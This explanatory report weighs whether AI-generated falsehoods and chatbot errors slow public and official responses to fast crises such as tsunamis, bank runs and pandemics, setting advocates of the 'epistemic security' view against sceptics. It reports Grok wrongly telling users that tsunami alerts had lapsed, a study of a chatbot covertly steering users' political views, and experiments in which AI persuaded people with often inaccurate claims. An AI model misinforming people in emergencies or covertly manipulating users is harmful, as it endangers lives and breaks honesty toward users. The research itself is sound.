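# How AI-degraded information affects the response to pandemics, nuclear incidents and other fast crises

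## How a crisis response depends on shared information

A fast crisis is an emergency, such as a tsunami, a radiation leak or the first weeks of a pandemic, in which harm arrives or spreads while people are still working out what is happening. Officials, responders and the public then need roughly the same understanding of events, early enough to act on it together. They get it from the information ecosystem, which is the people, media, platforms and institutions that produce, pass on and check a society's information. Generative AI, software that makes text, images, audio and video on request, became a large part of that ecosystem after 2022. It has made false material easy to produce, and many people now ask urgent questions of chatbots that sometimes answer wrongly. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a shared understanding harder to reach, and whether more people are harmed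 as a result in crises that AI did not cause.

Suppose a strong offshore earthquake sends a tsunami toward a coastal town. The wave will arrive in ninety minutes, and the county orders everyone to leave the low ground. One family sees an AI-generated video on social media that shows the harbour under water and the coast road destroyed, although the road is open. A neighbour asks a chatbot whether the evacuation order still stands, and it wrongly replies that officials have cancelled it. Some households decide it is too late to drive out, others unpack their cars, and many stay on their phones trying to find out what is true.

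On 29 July 2025, an earthquake off Russia triggered tsunami alerts around the Pacific. Beaty (2025) reports in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* that AI-generated videos of giant waves filled social media within minutes, and that Grok, the chatbot built into the platform X, wrongly told users that the alerts were no longer in effect. Many of the videos drew millions of views, but it is much harder to establish whether the false information caused anyone to leave later.

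In both cases AI would be a multiplier: something that increases the harm done by another hazard and need not cause a crisis itself.

### The response chain

The response chain is the series of steps between the first sign of a hazard and the moment people are safe: detect, verify, decide, warn, confirm, act. Much of what researchers know about it comes from *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), which reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency.

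Detection starts with whoever notices something abnormal, such as a seismologist reading instruments, a doctor with an odd cluster of pneumonia cases, or a driver who sees a tanker leaking. They need readings and enough knowledge of the normal range to recognise a departure from it. Detection takes longer when the signal is faint or nobody is looking. Because members of the public can also report a crisis first, a fabricated photograph of a burning plant can enter the response at this first stage.

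Somebody then has to verify that the signal is real and work out what it threatens. According to Mileti and Sorensen, a usable prediction covers when and where the hazard will strike, how large it will be, how likely it is and what it will do. Analysts lose time making these assessments, and they lose more passing the results on. In past emergencies, scientists held back for fear of being wrong, wrote in terms that officials could not follow, or did not know whom to call. A county sheriff responsible for sounding the siren after a chemical release may not know the difference between an individual dose and a population dose.

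The decision to warn usually falls to a mayor or county executive, who needs to know which streets will be affected, how soon and how many people are at risk more than they need the underlying data. Officials delay when they fear embarrassment, panic or an unnecessary evacuation, or when they are unsure whose decision it is. Waiting has some value, because another hour of readings may show that no warning is necessary. *Community Response to Hurricane Threat* reports that nearly 30% of the local jurisdictions it covers issued evacuation warnings before the US National Hurricane Center had issued a hurricane warning, while 5% waited more than 25 hours after it. Some of this variation is sensible, since a barrier island takes longer to empty than an inland suburb. But even without AI, this one step can take a day longer in one county than in another.

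A warning has to reach people. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *emergency planning data*, a guide for simulating flood evacuations, separates the time an alert takes to reach people from the time they then take to start protecting themselves. The time to reach people varies a good deal between day and night. For the time people take to act, the guide gives an example in which half the population has acted within eight minutes of the first alert. Officials also need to find out when people have misread a message, so that they can correct it. Mileti and Sorensen found this monitoring to be among the most neglected parts of warning the public.

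Finally, residents confirm the warning and act on it. Acting takes time even when nobody doubts the message. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) collects evidence that people are less likely to leave until their immediate family is together, and that they then spend more time packing, buying fuel and securing the house.

Crisis responses have always involved some delay, so a study of any one factor should measure only the delay that factor added. Anyone who blames AI for a slow evacuation has to show that the evacuation was slower than evacuations usually are.

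### Why people check before they move

*The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) describes the sequence a person typically goes through: hear the warning, understand it, believe it, decide that it applies to them, decide what to do, and do it. Each new message restarts the sequence. People do not usually act on the first warning they hear. They call relatives, turn on the television, look at what the neighbours are doing, and may wait for a third or fourth official message. This search for confirmation is the step most open to influence from what appears on a phone.

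Researchers who study warnings call the search for confirmation after an alert "milling." According to the National Academies, it occurs whatever the hazard, the source of the alert or the technology that delivers it. People did this even after the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports that most of the residents surveyed had spent the time looking for more information instead of taking shelter at once.

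Milling, or searching for confirmation before acting on a warning, is reasonable because it is how people discover false alarms. Mileti and Sorensen found that it also helps people understand and believe genuine warnings. People search more when the original warning is vague or when officials do not repeat it. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) tested mobile alerts of different lengths and found that longer ones reduced people's inclination to search for confirmation. They measured what respondents intended to do, so the study is weaker evidence that longer alerts save time. Still, it undercuts the common advice to keep warnings as short as possible.

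Conflicting messages lengthen the search for confirmation. Suppose a resident will leave after two sources confirm an evacuation order, and each check takes three minutes. The search takes six minutes if every source confirms the order. If only half do, the resident needs four checks on average, which take twelve minutes. (In general, if each check has a probability *p* of confirming the order, a person who wants *n* confirmations makes *n*/*p* checks on average.) This assumes that the resident ignores sources that disagree. A resident who counts them as evidence against the order will search for longer, or give up and stay.

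Conflicting information can also lead people to leave when officials have not advised them to. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of the evacuees cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason, according to Mileti and Peek. Evacuees gave these reasons to interviewers afterwards and may have had others, but their answers suggest that many families responded to contradictory statements about radiation by choosing the cautious option. The contradictions made people's actions less likely to match the official advice. In a town with one road out, a rush of people who were never in danger can stop others from escaping.

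In 1990, Mileti and Sorensen also regarded inconsistent messages as typical of any warning, with official messages competing against what neighbours said. The problem therefore predates AI, which can only add to it by making contradictory messages more numerous, faster or more convincing.

### Why correct private beliefs are not enough

The evacuation can stall even if everyone in the town knows that the order stands. The state police will open the inbound lanes to outbound traffic only if the town is emptying. The bus company will send its drivers only if those lanes are open to them. The school inland will open as a shelter only if buses are coming. All three also know that the order stands, but each loses something by acting alone.

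Suppose each of the three thinks it 80% likely that any given one of the others has the same facts and will act on them. If the two are independent, the chance that both will act is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If each wants to be 70% sure that both others will act before committing itself, all three wait. If the 80% rises to 90%, the chance that both will act becomes 81%, and all three go ahead. The wave and their beliefs about it are the same in both cases, and only their expectations of one another differ.

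Game theorists call the full form of this condition common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A siren comes close to creating common knowledge, because people who hear it can assume that the whole street heard it too. A personal feed does not, and a chatbot's reply on one person's screen is even further from doing so, because the man next door in the example cannot tell what the chatbot told anyone else.

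The evidence for this argument from real evacuations is indirect. Mileti and Peek report that households are strongly influenced to leave when their neighbours and friends do. That fits the argument, but a neighbour's departure is also a sign that the danger is real, so the finding does not separate the two effects. The evidence from organisations is more direct. Mileti and Sorensen found that coordination between agencies is essential but commonly poor, and that gaps appear when each agency assumes another is doing the job. They recommended that one lead agency make sure everybody's expectations are known and shared.

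People can take many protective actions without coordinating, such as walking uphill to escape a flood. Coordination matters when safety depends on shared roads and crews or, as in an epidemic, on how other people behave. This is why the definition of crisis-time epistemic capacity includes agreement. The term means how quickly and accurately a society can learn what is happening during a crisis and agree enough to act.

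### Three ways for information to fail

In a crisis, people may believe misinformation, the general term for false information. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads with intent to deceive. A growing share of false information is synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), a fact-check from September, covered a series of viral videos announcing made-up severe weather, each aimed at one American state. Misinformation also spreads without AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Misinformation Management during Natural Disasters* (Komendantova and Erokhin, 2025) describes a rumour during Hurricanes Harvey and Irma that officials would check immigration status at evacuation shelters, which gave some residents a reason to stay away. People can also form false beliefs when nobody intends to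 deceive them. When the US National Weather Service posted a map of expected flooding during the Oroville Dam crisis in California, many people misread it as an evacuation order for all of Sacramento County.

People may also doubt true information. Once convincing fakes exist, anyone with something to hide can dismiss genuine footage as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. A plant operator could, for example, claim that real pictures of a leak are fake. Beaty extends the idea to residents who hesitate over a genuine warning because they have seen so many false ones, though strictly nobody gains an advantage from their doubt.

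People may also fail to find the truth in time without believing anything false. An information void is a period when demand for facts about an event exceeds the supply of verified ones. Mileti and Sorensen used the phrase for the hours after a first warning, when people want far more information than the message contains. Komendantova and Erokhin note that rumour fills the gap when official sources are slow, and *Emergency Management and Information Integrity* (Adam, Lai and colleagues, 2023) describes a surge of rumours, disinformation and scams as a normal feature of crises. An infodemic is an excess of information, true and false, during an outbreak. It has much the same effect on people searching for reliable guidance, because it makes that guidance hard to find. *Experiences of Public Health Professionals Regarding Crisis Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Okuhara and colleagues,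 2025) reviewed 17 studies covering 367 health professionals and identified the infodemic as one of seven themes, alongside poor partnerships and burnout. These are the professionals' own accounts of what made their work hard, and they do not show how the public behaved.

Fixing one information failure can make another worse, so it matters which one is occurring. Teaching people to distrust dramatic footage protects them against fakes but may also lead them to dismiss real footage. A careful correction answers a falsehood but doesn't help someone who needed it an hour earlier.

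### Where the disagreement lies

Some researchers and officials think that AI is eroding epistemic security, a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, shares and judges reliable information, and that this multiplies the harm from other hazards. *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026) similarly describes rumours that spread faster than emergency managers can respond and that slow disaster relief. Sceptics reply that AI adds little to the falsehoods that have long circulated, and that the fear of AI falsehoods is out of proportion to their effect. Others hold that the worst delays come from institutions hesitating, contradicting one another or withholding what they know.

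Four questions are in dispute. How has AI changed the information people see in a crisis? Does false information delay action by responders or the public? How much harm does a delay of a given length cause? Which measures keep people well informed during a crisis?

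## The case that AI-degraded information multiplies other risks

The view that AI multiplies the harm from other hazards grew out of an older argument about public cooperation. A democratic government cannot force people to do most of what a crisis requires, such as getting vaccinated or staying away from relatives, so it depends on their agreeing that the danger is real and the remedy works. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), by one of the researchers who developed the argument, uses Covid-19 vaccines to explain that if enough people refuse one, nobody can get out of the pandemic, including those who had the injection. In this argument, AI is a new and inexpensive way of making agreement harder.

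### The 2020 report

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) sets out the argument at length. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) produced the report with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. Under the report's definition of epistemic security, a country with excellent scientists is still insecure if the public cannot tell their statements from imitations.

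The evidence came from workshops in which the organisers and professionals with an interest in misinformation, information technology or crisis response wrote six scenarios. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* lists them: a global health crisis, an economic collapse, a state fake news campaign, a character assassination, a xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public loses all ability to tell truth from fiction. For each scenario, the group drew a systems map showing how adversaries, groups trying to end the crisis, and the public and other affected groups influence one another. They then marked the points where somebody could intervene.

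The same weaknesses appeared on many of the maps. Adversaries can reach more people than they used to, and so can "blunderers", the report's word for people who spread falsehoods by accident. The Star's article gives the example of a vaccine researcher whose slightly alarmist remark in an interview sets off an anti-vaccination campaign. People also receive more information than they can attend to, and closed online groups reject whatever contradicts them. Readers find it harder to judge a source when software has written the text or chosen what they see.

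Seger and colleagues concluded that governments should not treat these weaknesses as separate problems, because fixing one can make another worse. For example, CSER suggests fining outlets that skip basic fact-checking, but the fines might delay accurate reports in the first hour of an emergency.

CSER pointed to the pandemic then under way as proof that the problem was real. It blamed a slower public response on both inaccurate information and the muzzling of important sources, but did not estimate how much slower the response was or how much each cause contributed. Institutions do the muzzling, so even this early statement of the case did not blame falsehoods alone.

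### The rising threshold

Three years later Seger put forward a version of the argument that does not depend on information getting worse. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), based the case on a rising "threshold level of epistemic security", meaning the level a society needs in order to prepare for and respond to the dangers it faces. With the reasons for the rise filled in, the argument runs as follows:

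1. A society needs some minimum level of epistemic security to respond effectively to a given hazard.
2. The hazards that societies face are becoming faster and more severe, which leaves less time to agree on a response and makes mistakes more costly.
3. So the minimum level is rising.
4. Actual epistemic security is not rising as quickly.
5. So a society can fall below the minimum even if its information is as good as it ever was.

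Suppose a town needs six hours to learn of a danger, agree on what to do and evacuate the low ground. It can cope with a flood that gives twelve hours' notice but not with a chemical release that gives four. If AI-generated falsehoods add two hours to its response, both outcomes stay the same. The delay changes the outcome only for hazards that give between six and eight hours' notice. On this argument, a small loss of epistemic security can be harmless for years and then matter a great deal when such a hazard occurs.

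The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which holds better for some hazards than for others. Bank runs have become faster. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) suggests that AI could make a run at a large international bank even faster. The paper also estimates that an AI system that attacks computers on its own could cut the usual time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation from months to hours or minutes. Natural hazards have not sped up in this way. Tsunamis cross the Pacific no faster than they did in 1960, and forecasters now detect them sooner.

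The evidence on severity is mixed too. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He found that Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions and spurred better vaccine development.

Evidence that notice times across the main hazards are stable or lengthening would refute the argument, as would evidence that the time societies need to agree has shrunk at least as fast as the notice hazards give. Seger concedes part of the second point in the December 2022 article *Exploring epistemic security*, writing that in access to good information the world is "more epistemically secure than ever before" and locating the weakness in people's ability to sort true from false. The first premise is also open to challenge, because some protection needs no public agreement. A sea wall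 works whatever people believe about the wave, and a town that builds one has lowered its own threshold.

AI appears nowhere in the five steps. If they are sound, governments should care more about crisis information, but that might be true even in a world without AI. The multiplier view also requires the claim that AI lowers a society's epistemic security.

Seger's reason, in the 2022 article, is that people short of time use shortcuts to decide what to believe, such as how many others believe it and whether the people close to them do. Automated accounts can make a rare opinion look common, and a deepfake, which is an AI-made imitation of a real person's face or voice, can make a trusted figure appear to endorse it. This can distort milling, because a resident who looks online to see whether the neighbours are leaving may be reading posts from fake accounts.

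Distrust can also do damage. Seger imagines someone who receives a text warning of a nuclear strike, suspects it is fake and has no real way of knowing. She also suggests that a disinformation campaign could distract officials from a developing danger and so delay its detection.

### Five steps to a bank run

Seger (2026) used the workshop method again in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*. In September 2025, the think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Turing Institute brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government, who developed four scenarios. In one, deepfakes falsely blame a minority community for a far-right chemical attack. In another, the legal system breaks down because nobody can verify digital records. In a third, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cut off essential services.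 The last is a run on British banks.

The experts mapped how citizens, malicious actors, governments, platforms and service providers affected one another in each scenario, then added possible measures to the maps to see their effects. They concluded that no single measure would be enough. Seven areas for action, from local news to cybersecurity, recurred in all four scenarios.

*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes the bank run in the most detail. The run begins slowly, with a hostile state circulating exaggerated but plausible reports about the health of British banks. States ran information operations like this against the UK before generative AI and still do. The technology mainly makes them cheaper.

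Then investigators uncover small but real thefts from bank accounts, and propagandists present them as something the banks had been hiding. This is the most damaging step, because official reassurances then look like part of the cover-up. Seger notes that only 43% of Britons consider the government trustworthy. But people who distrust the government in general may still believe it will protect their savings.

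Next, panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures. Only this step clearly depends on AI. As a precedent, Seger cites a scam that used fabricated video of Martin Lewis, a British personal finance broadcaster, to persuade one person to put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist. Getting thousands of depositors to act on the same afternoon would be much harder, since journalists and Lewis himself would be denying the video.

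The surge in withdrawals then overwhelms the banks' apps and payment systems, and customers who cannot see their balances take the outage as a sign of insolvency. Banks with old computer systems have had outages even without disinformation. Finally, one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and the public takes this as confirmation that the banks are collapsing.

A false report that a bank is failing can help cause the failure, and so become partly true. Banks lend out most of what depositors give them, so even a healthy bank can fail if enough people ask for their money at once. Finance is therefore an unusually strong example of the danger of false information, but a poor guide to floods or epidemics, where the hazard does not depend on what anyone believes about it.

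If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, the probability is about 33%. Each step that a workshop adds makes the story easier to picture but less likely. Disinformation could also start a run in other ways, so the total risk would be at least as high as these figures. Those other routes also explain why the experts found no single remedy, because blocking any one step would be enough if the five steps were the only way to a run.

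### What happened at Metro Bank

Seger cites a real case in which a false rumour set off withdrawals, at the British lender Metro Bank in May 2019. Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank's PR fire* reported that a WhatsApp message told anyone with an account or a safe-deposit box there to empty it because the bank faced "a lot of financial difficulties". Further rumours claimed that the branches would not open on the Monday. Business Insider described dozens of customers queuing that Saturday at the Harrow branch in north-west London, where staff had no idea why they had come. The Week's *Metro Bank* reported that hundreds of people went to branches.

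Metro Bank was solvent, but the rumour had some basis in fact. In January the bank had disclosed an accounting error that wiped more than £1.5 billion off its market value and forced it to raise £350 million, according to Business Recorder (2019). Its shares, worth 4,040 pence in March 2018, closed at 475 pence on the Monday after the queues. Bank Innovation's *A WhatsApp rumor challenges a challenger bank* (2019) reported that they were up slightly early the next day.

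The episode shows that a partly true rumour can bring people to a bank within a weekend, with no AI involved. It does not support the later steps of the scenario, because payment systems did not fail and the panic did not spread to other banks. The bank said that the vast majority of people were reassured. Wolf Street's *After Shares Collapse, Mini Bank-Run Begins* (2019), a critical commentary, adds that some important business clients, many with more than the £85,000 per customer that Britain's deposit insurance then covered, had already left because of the accounting error, which was real, not rumoured.

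### Risk factors and multipliers

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separates existential risks from existential risk factors, a distinction that helps state the multiplier claim precisely. A risk factor would not end humanity but could make it much more susceptible to something that would, according to an interview with him in the Los Angeles Review of Books. His usual example is war between great powers, which he thinks may contribute at least as much existential risk as all natural hazards combined.

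Ord measures a risk factor as the current total risk minus the risk that would remain if the factor were as small as anyone could make it. In a hypothetical case where total risk is 10%, and would be 9% with the best achievable information, poor information accounts for one percentage point. Planners could compare that point directly with the risk from asteroids or engineered viruses. The same subtraction works for ordinary disasters if one counts deaths instead of the probability of extinction.

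It also shows why people who study catastrophes care about small effects. If degraded information raised the deaths from any hazard by 5%, a flood that would otherwise kill 20 people would kill 21, and a pandemic that would otherwise kill a million would kill 50,000 more. Nobody knows whether the true figure is 5%, and it may differ between hazards.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, devoted its March 2026 issue to the same idea. In the opening essay, *Introduction*, Drollette (2026) grants that deception is ancient but argues that the realism and volume of AI-made fakes are new, and enough to overwhelm any timely effort to sort out what is real. The issue includes Herbert Lin's scenarios of AI-driven nuclear escalation.

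It also includes an article by Lisa Fazio on health misinformation from the leaders of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Such misinformation is a problem for any plan that relies on restoring trust in official sources, because more trust does harm when the officials are wrong. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object more broadly to treating knowledge as something to be "secured" and warn that this can lead to pervasive surveillance. Their objection concerns how governments might respond to false information, not whether false information makes crises deadlier.

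*Cognitive manipulation and AI will shape disinformation in 2026* (Singh and Jagolinzer, 2026) reports that the World Economic Forum's latest Global Risks Report places misinformation and disinformation among the top short-term global risks. The ranking comes from a survey of experts and leaders, so it measures how worried they are. Experts who took part in 2026 research by Crest Advisory, a British consultancy, were less gloomy. They broadly expected the UK's emergency responders to handle the immediate response to a crisis well, although the researchers warned of complacency.

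### Whether the workshops predicted anything

Scenario workshops can uncover weaknesses that nobody had noticed, and a group that has mapped a bank run will probably handle a real one better. But workshops cannot show how often false information makes a crisis worse. To measure that, researchers would have to compare responses to crises in which falsehoods circulated, including the many that ended without trouble, with responses to similar crises in which few did. The 2025 workshop began from scenarios in which information fails, so its participants were bound to conclude that information failure matters, and the fact that the same remedies suited all four scenarios is unsurprising. Seger writes that if the bank run has not happened, this is because the right combination of factors has not yet aligned, but that explanation would fit any disaster that has not happened.

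She does offer one piece of evidence that the method works. She writes that similar exercises by the same researchers anticipated the communication failures of the Covid-19 pandemic and dynamics like those of the 2024 Southport riots, when false claims about an attacker's identity spread in England before officials released the facts.

The dates support her claim about the pandemic. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* places the first epistemic security workshop in October 2018, and CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) lists others in November 2018 and January 2019, almost a year before the first known cases of Covid-19. distillations/constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), a newsletter that discusses the 2026 report, describes the 2018 health scenario as a pandemic with speculation about its origin, much disinformation and a heavier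 burden on health services, all of which later happened.

The forecast was fairly easy, however, because rumours about origins and cures have accompanied most large outbreaks, and the word "infodemic" dates from the SARS epidemic of 2003. The report containing the scenarios came out in October 2020, seven months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, so the 2018 workshop notes would be better evidence of what the participants foresaw.

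The claim about Southport is weaker. The closest of the original six scenarios is xenophobic ethnic cleansing, which is far worse than a week of riots, and Britain had seen riots fed by rumour long before 2018. Neither the economic collapse nor the epistemic babble has occurred. With six broad scenarios and no deadlines, some resemblance to later events was likely even if the method has no predictive power. The four scenarios from 2025 are a better test because they are already in print, but scoring them fairly would require a date and a probability for each.

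## The case that the danger from AI falsehoods is overstated

Sceptics accept that AI has made falsehoods easier to produce, but doubt that many more people believe them as a result. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes this argument in response to fears that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to individual readers. The article is a commentary on earlier research, most of which predates generative AI.

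### Supply and demand

A larger supply of falsehoods changes what people consume only if they wanted more than they could get. Simon, Altay and Mercier think people could already get as many as they wanted. Inventing a story was easy before AI, false articles rarely sit behind paywalls, and many false posts already went unnoticed. People who read a lot of false stories tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, so they seek such stories out. Conspiracy theories, for example, are easy to find online in every country, yet they are more popular in countries with more corruption.

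Attention also limits the effect. A false video does nothing until somebody watches it, and people do not have more time to watch when software makes more videos.

More realistic fakes add little, on this view, because anyone who wanted a convincing fake picture could already make one in Photoshop. Propagandists often used an old photograph with a false caption instead, which worked well enough. AI can also improve reliable journalism. The three researchers cite an estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for AI to tip the balance toward misinformation. The figure is so high because people read far more true stories than false ones. For someone who reads 98 true stories and two false ones a month, doubling the false stories adds two, and a 2% increase in the true ones adds about two as well. False stories therefore need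 about fifty times the percentage growth to add the same number.

That calculation suits elections, where voters' knowledge depends on months of reading. In an evacuation, one false story about the escape route can matter more than 98 true stories about other subjects.

AI makes it cheaper to write a different message for every voter, but not to deliver each one. Earlier studies of targeted political advertising found mostly small effects.

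Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies and acknowledged that AI might do more harm elsewhere. They also set aside the false answers that chatbots give by accident, because they saw no clear way for these to spread far enough to threaten society. Grok's wrong reply about the tsunami alerts in July 2025 was such a mistake.

After the 2024 elections, two of them, Simon and Altay (2025), concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted wave of AI manipulation had not come, and that politicians' own willingness to lie had mattered more. They now assumed, however, that cheap, high-quality production helps people who spread falsehoods more than it helps newsrooms, which have reputations to protect. They also accepted that AI content could have a stronger effect in a "data void", where few messages circulate, but saw no reason it would do better there than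 other content.

This time they also considered chatbot errors, arguing that people already cope with inaccurate statements from friends and family and will treat a chatbot's mistakes in much the same way. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone in a town who asks, whereas friends tend to make different mistakes from one another.

The dispute has since moved to how misinformation affects behaviour. Altay and Mercier (2026) argue in *Misinformation is a symptom* that deeper problems such as polarisation and mistrust explain both why people accept falsehoods and why they behave as they do. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) reply in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that the influence runs both ways. Altay and Mercier's account is plausible for vaccine refusal, which may follow from years of distrust, but less so for a resident who wrongly believes the coast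 road is flooded, because people can make that mistake without any prior grievance.

### How much false content people see

The sceptics' main evidence is that most people see little misinformation. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024). In a typical study, researchers take a list of websites that fact-checkers or rating companies consider untrustworthy and calculate the share of people's online visits that go to them. One widely used list has 490 sites.

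Untrustworthy sites make up a small share of the media people consume. They received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 presidential election, and between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic across the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. When television is included, fake news sites make up about 0.1% of what Americans consume. The typical person sees less than these averages suggest, because a small group does most of the viewing. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites.

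Budak and colleagues also warn against citing large numbers without a total for comparison. In early 2023, the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States had 776 million views, 0.04% of all US views on the platform that quarter. By the same reasoning, the millions of views for the fake tsunami videos are weak evidence of how many people they misled.

But the method would have missed those videos. Most of the studies have no data on what people see inside apps, particularly on phones, so watching a false clip on TikTok does not count as a visit to a listed website. Rating whole sites counts true stories on bad sites as misinformation and overlooks false stories on good ones. Politicians and mainstream broadcasters often carry false claims to much larger audiences than fringe sites reach. The shares of visits and web traffic date from before ChatGPT. Budak and colleagues expect people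 outside the United States and Western Europe to see more false and extremist content, though data from those places are scarce.

Studies of posts on individual platforms report much higher figures. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* puts misinformation and disinformation at about 25% of TikTok posts and 12% of YouTube posts, weighted by how many people saw them. These percentages apply to the project's samples and can hardly describe everything people watch, most of which has nothing to do with news, so they do not contradict the finding that misinformation is a small part of the average person's day. They do suggest that someone who opens TikTok to learn about a public issue, much as residents check their phones after an alert, has a fair chance of seeing a falsehood.

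AI's share of false content appears small. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on advanced AI, that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. This counts only items that somebody both flagged and recognised as AI-generated. The true share is probably higher, since the same review describes studies in which people identified deepfakes no better than chance. But it would have to be many times higher for AI to account for most misinformation.

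In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that low exposure makes the problem minor, and worry that policymakers will use it to justify doing nothing. Simon, Altay and Mercier worry instead that exaggerated warnings reduce trust in accurate news. Either mistake could delay the response to an emergency, because officials might fail to correct a dangerous rumour or residents might doubt a genuine alert.

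### What chatbots can persuade people to believe

Low exposure would be less reassuring if AI were unusually persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested the persuasiveness of 19 AI models with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed a political issue with a model assigned to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale.

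The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations with two leading models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models. Among participants contacted a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The experiment supports the sceptics on personalisation, since giving the models information about the participant never added more than one point. But it counts against them on quality. Unlike Photoshop, which gave propagandists better pictures, the models could answer a reader's objections one by one. They were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the settings that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Under the most persuasive settings, about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since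 one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information.

In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI-written propaganda shifted readers' views by 21 points, and real covert propaganda written by people shifted them by 23. This fits the sceptics' view that AI mostly does cheaply what people could already do.

Actions matter more than opinions in a crisis. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not reliably produce the most signatures. Experiments that measure only opinions can therefore predict poorly what people will do.

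Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to have the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied more ordinary use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for planning trips, checking facts and other everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

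Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Other participants had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end of the study, which moved their opinions by roughly half a point, about ten times as much.

The hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work, because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. Rarity does not fully explain the result, since participants with the most openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a chat about money is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

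Simon made a related point in a September 2026 article for Transformer, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier had called it unproven that AI could write more persuasive personalised content. The sceptics' strongest argument now is that persuasive conversations with AI seldom take place. Bengio and colleagues likewise found limited evidence that real-world manipulation by AI is widespread, or more effective than manipulation by humans.

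Persuasion may also be the wrong harm to measure. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that misinformation now works partly by eroding shared standards of truth, which leaves people uncertain and distrustful whether or not they believe a particular falsehood. Someone who concludes that no report can be trusted would count as unpersuaded in most of these experiments.

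### Whether the findings hold in an emergency

Almost all of this evidence comes from elections and everyday politics. The supply-and-demand argument assumes that people already have all the falsehoods they want, but this can fail for a few hours in an information void, when a rumour can help meet the demand for news. Reliable sources may meet that demand instead. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite research finding that people turned to trustworthy news outlets during the 2020 pandemic. But outlets had weeks to gather facts about the virus, while a broadcaster may have little to report beyond the alert in the first half hour after an earthquake.

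Emergencies also remove the obstacle that Velez and colleagues found. Their chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up its subject, whereas a resident who asks whether the evacuation order still stands has already raised the subject and wants an answer. Voters often have firm views about political issues, but the resident is unlikely to have firm views about whether a particular road has flooded.

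On the other hand, residents have a much stronger reason to get the answer right, so they will probably check. This checking, known as milling, protects them from believing a falsehood but delays their departure. A resident who spends four minutes establishing that a video of a flooded road is fake leaves four minutes later. A survey the next day would show that the video had fooled nobody, but it would miss the delay.

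As evidence that people are not gullible, Simon and Altay cite a review of experiments in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. This eases the worry that voters will believe anything, but it is less reassuring in a crisis, when officials need people to believe a genuine warning the first time they hear it.

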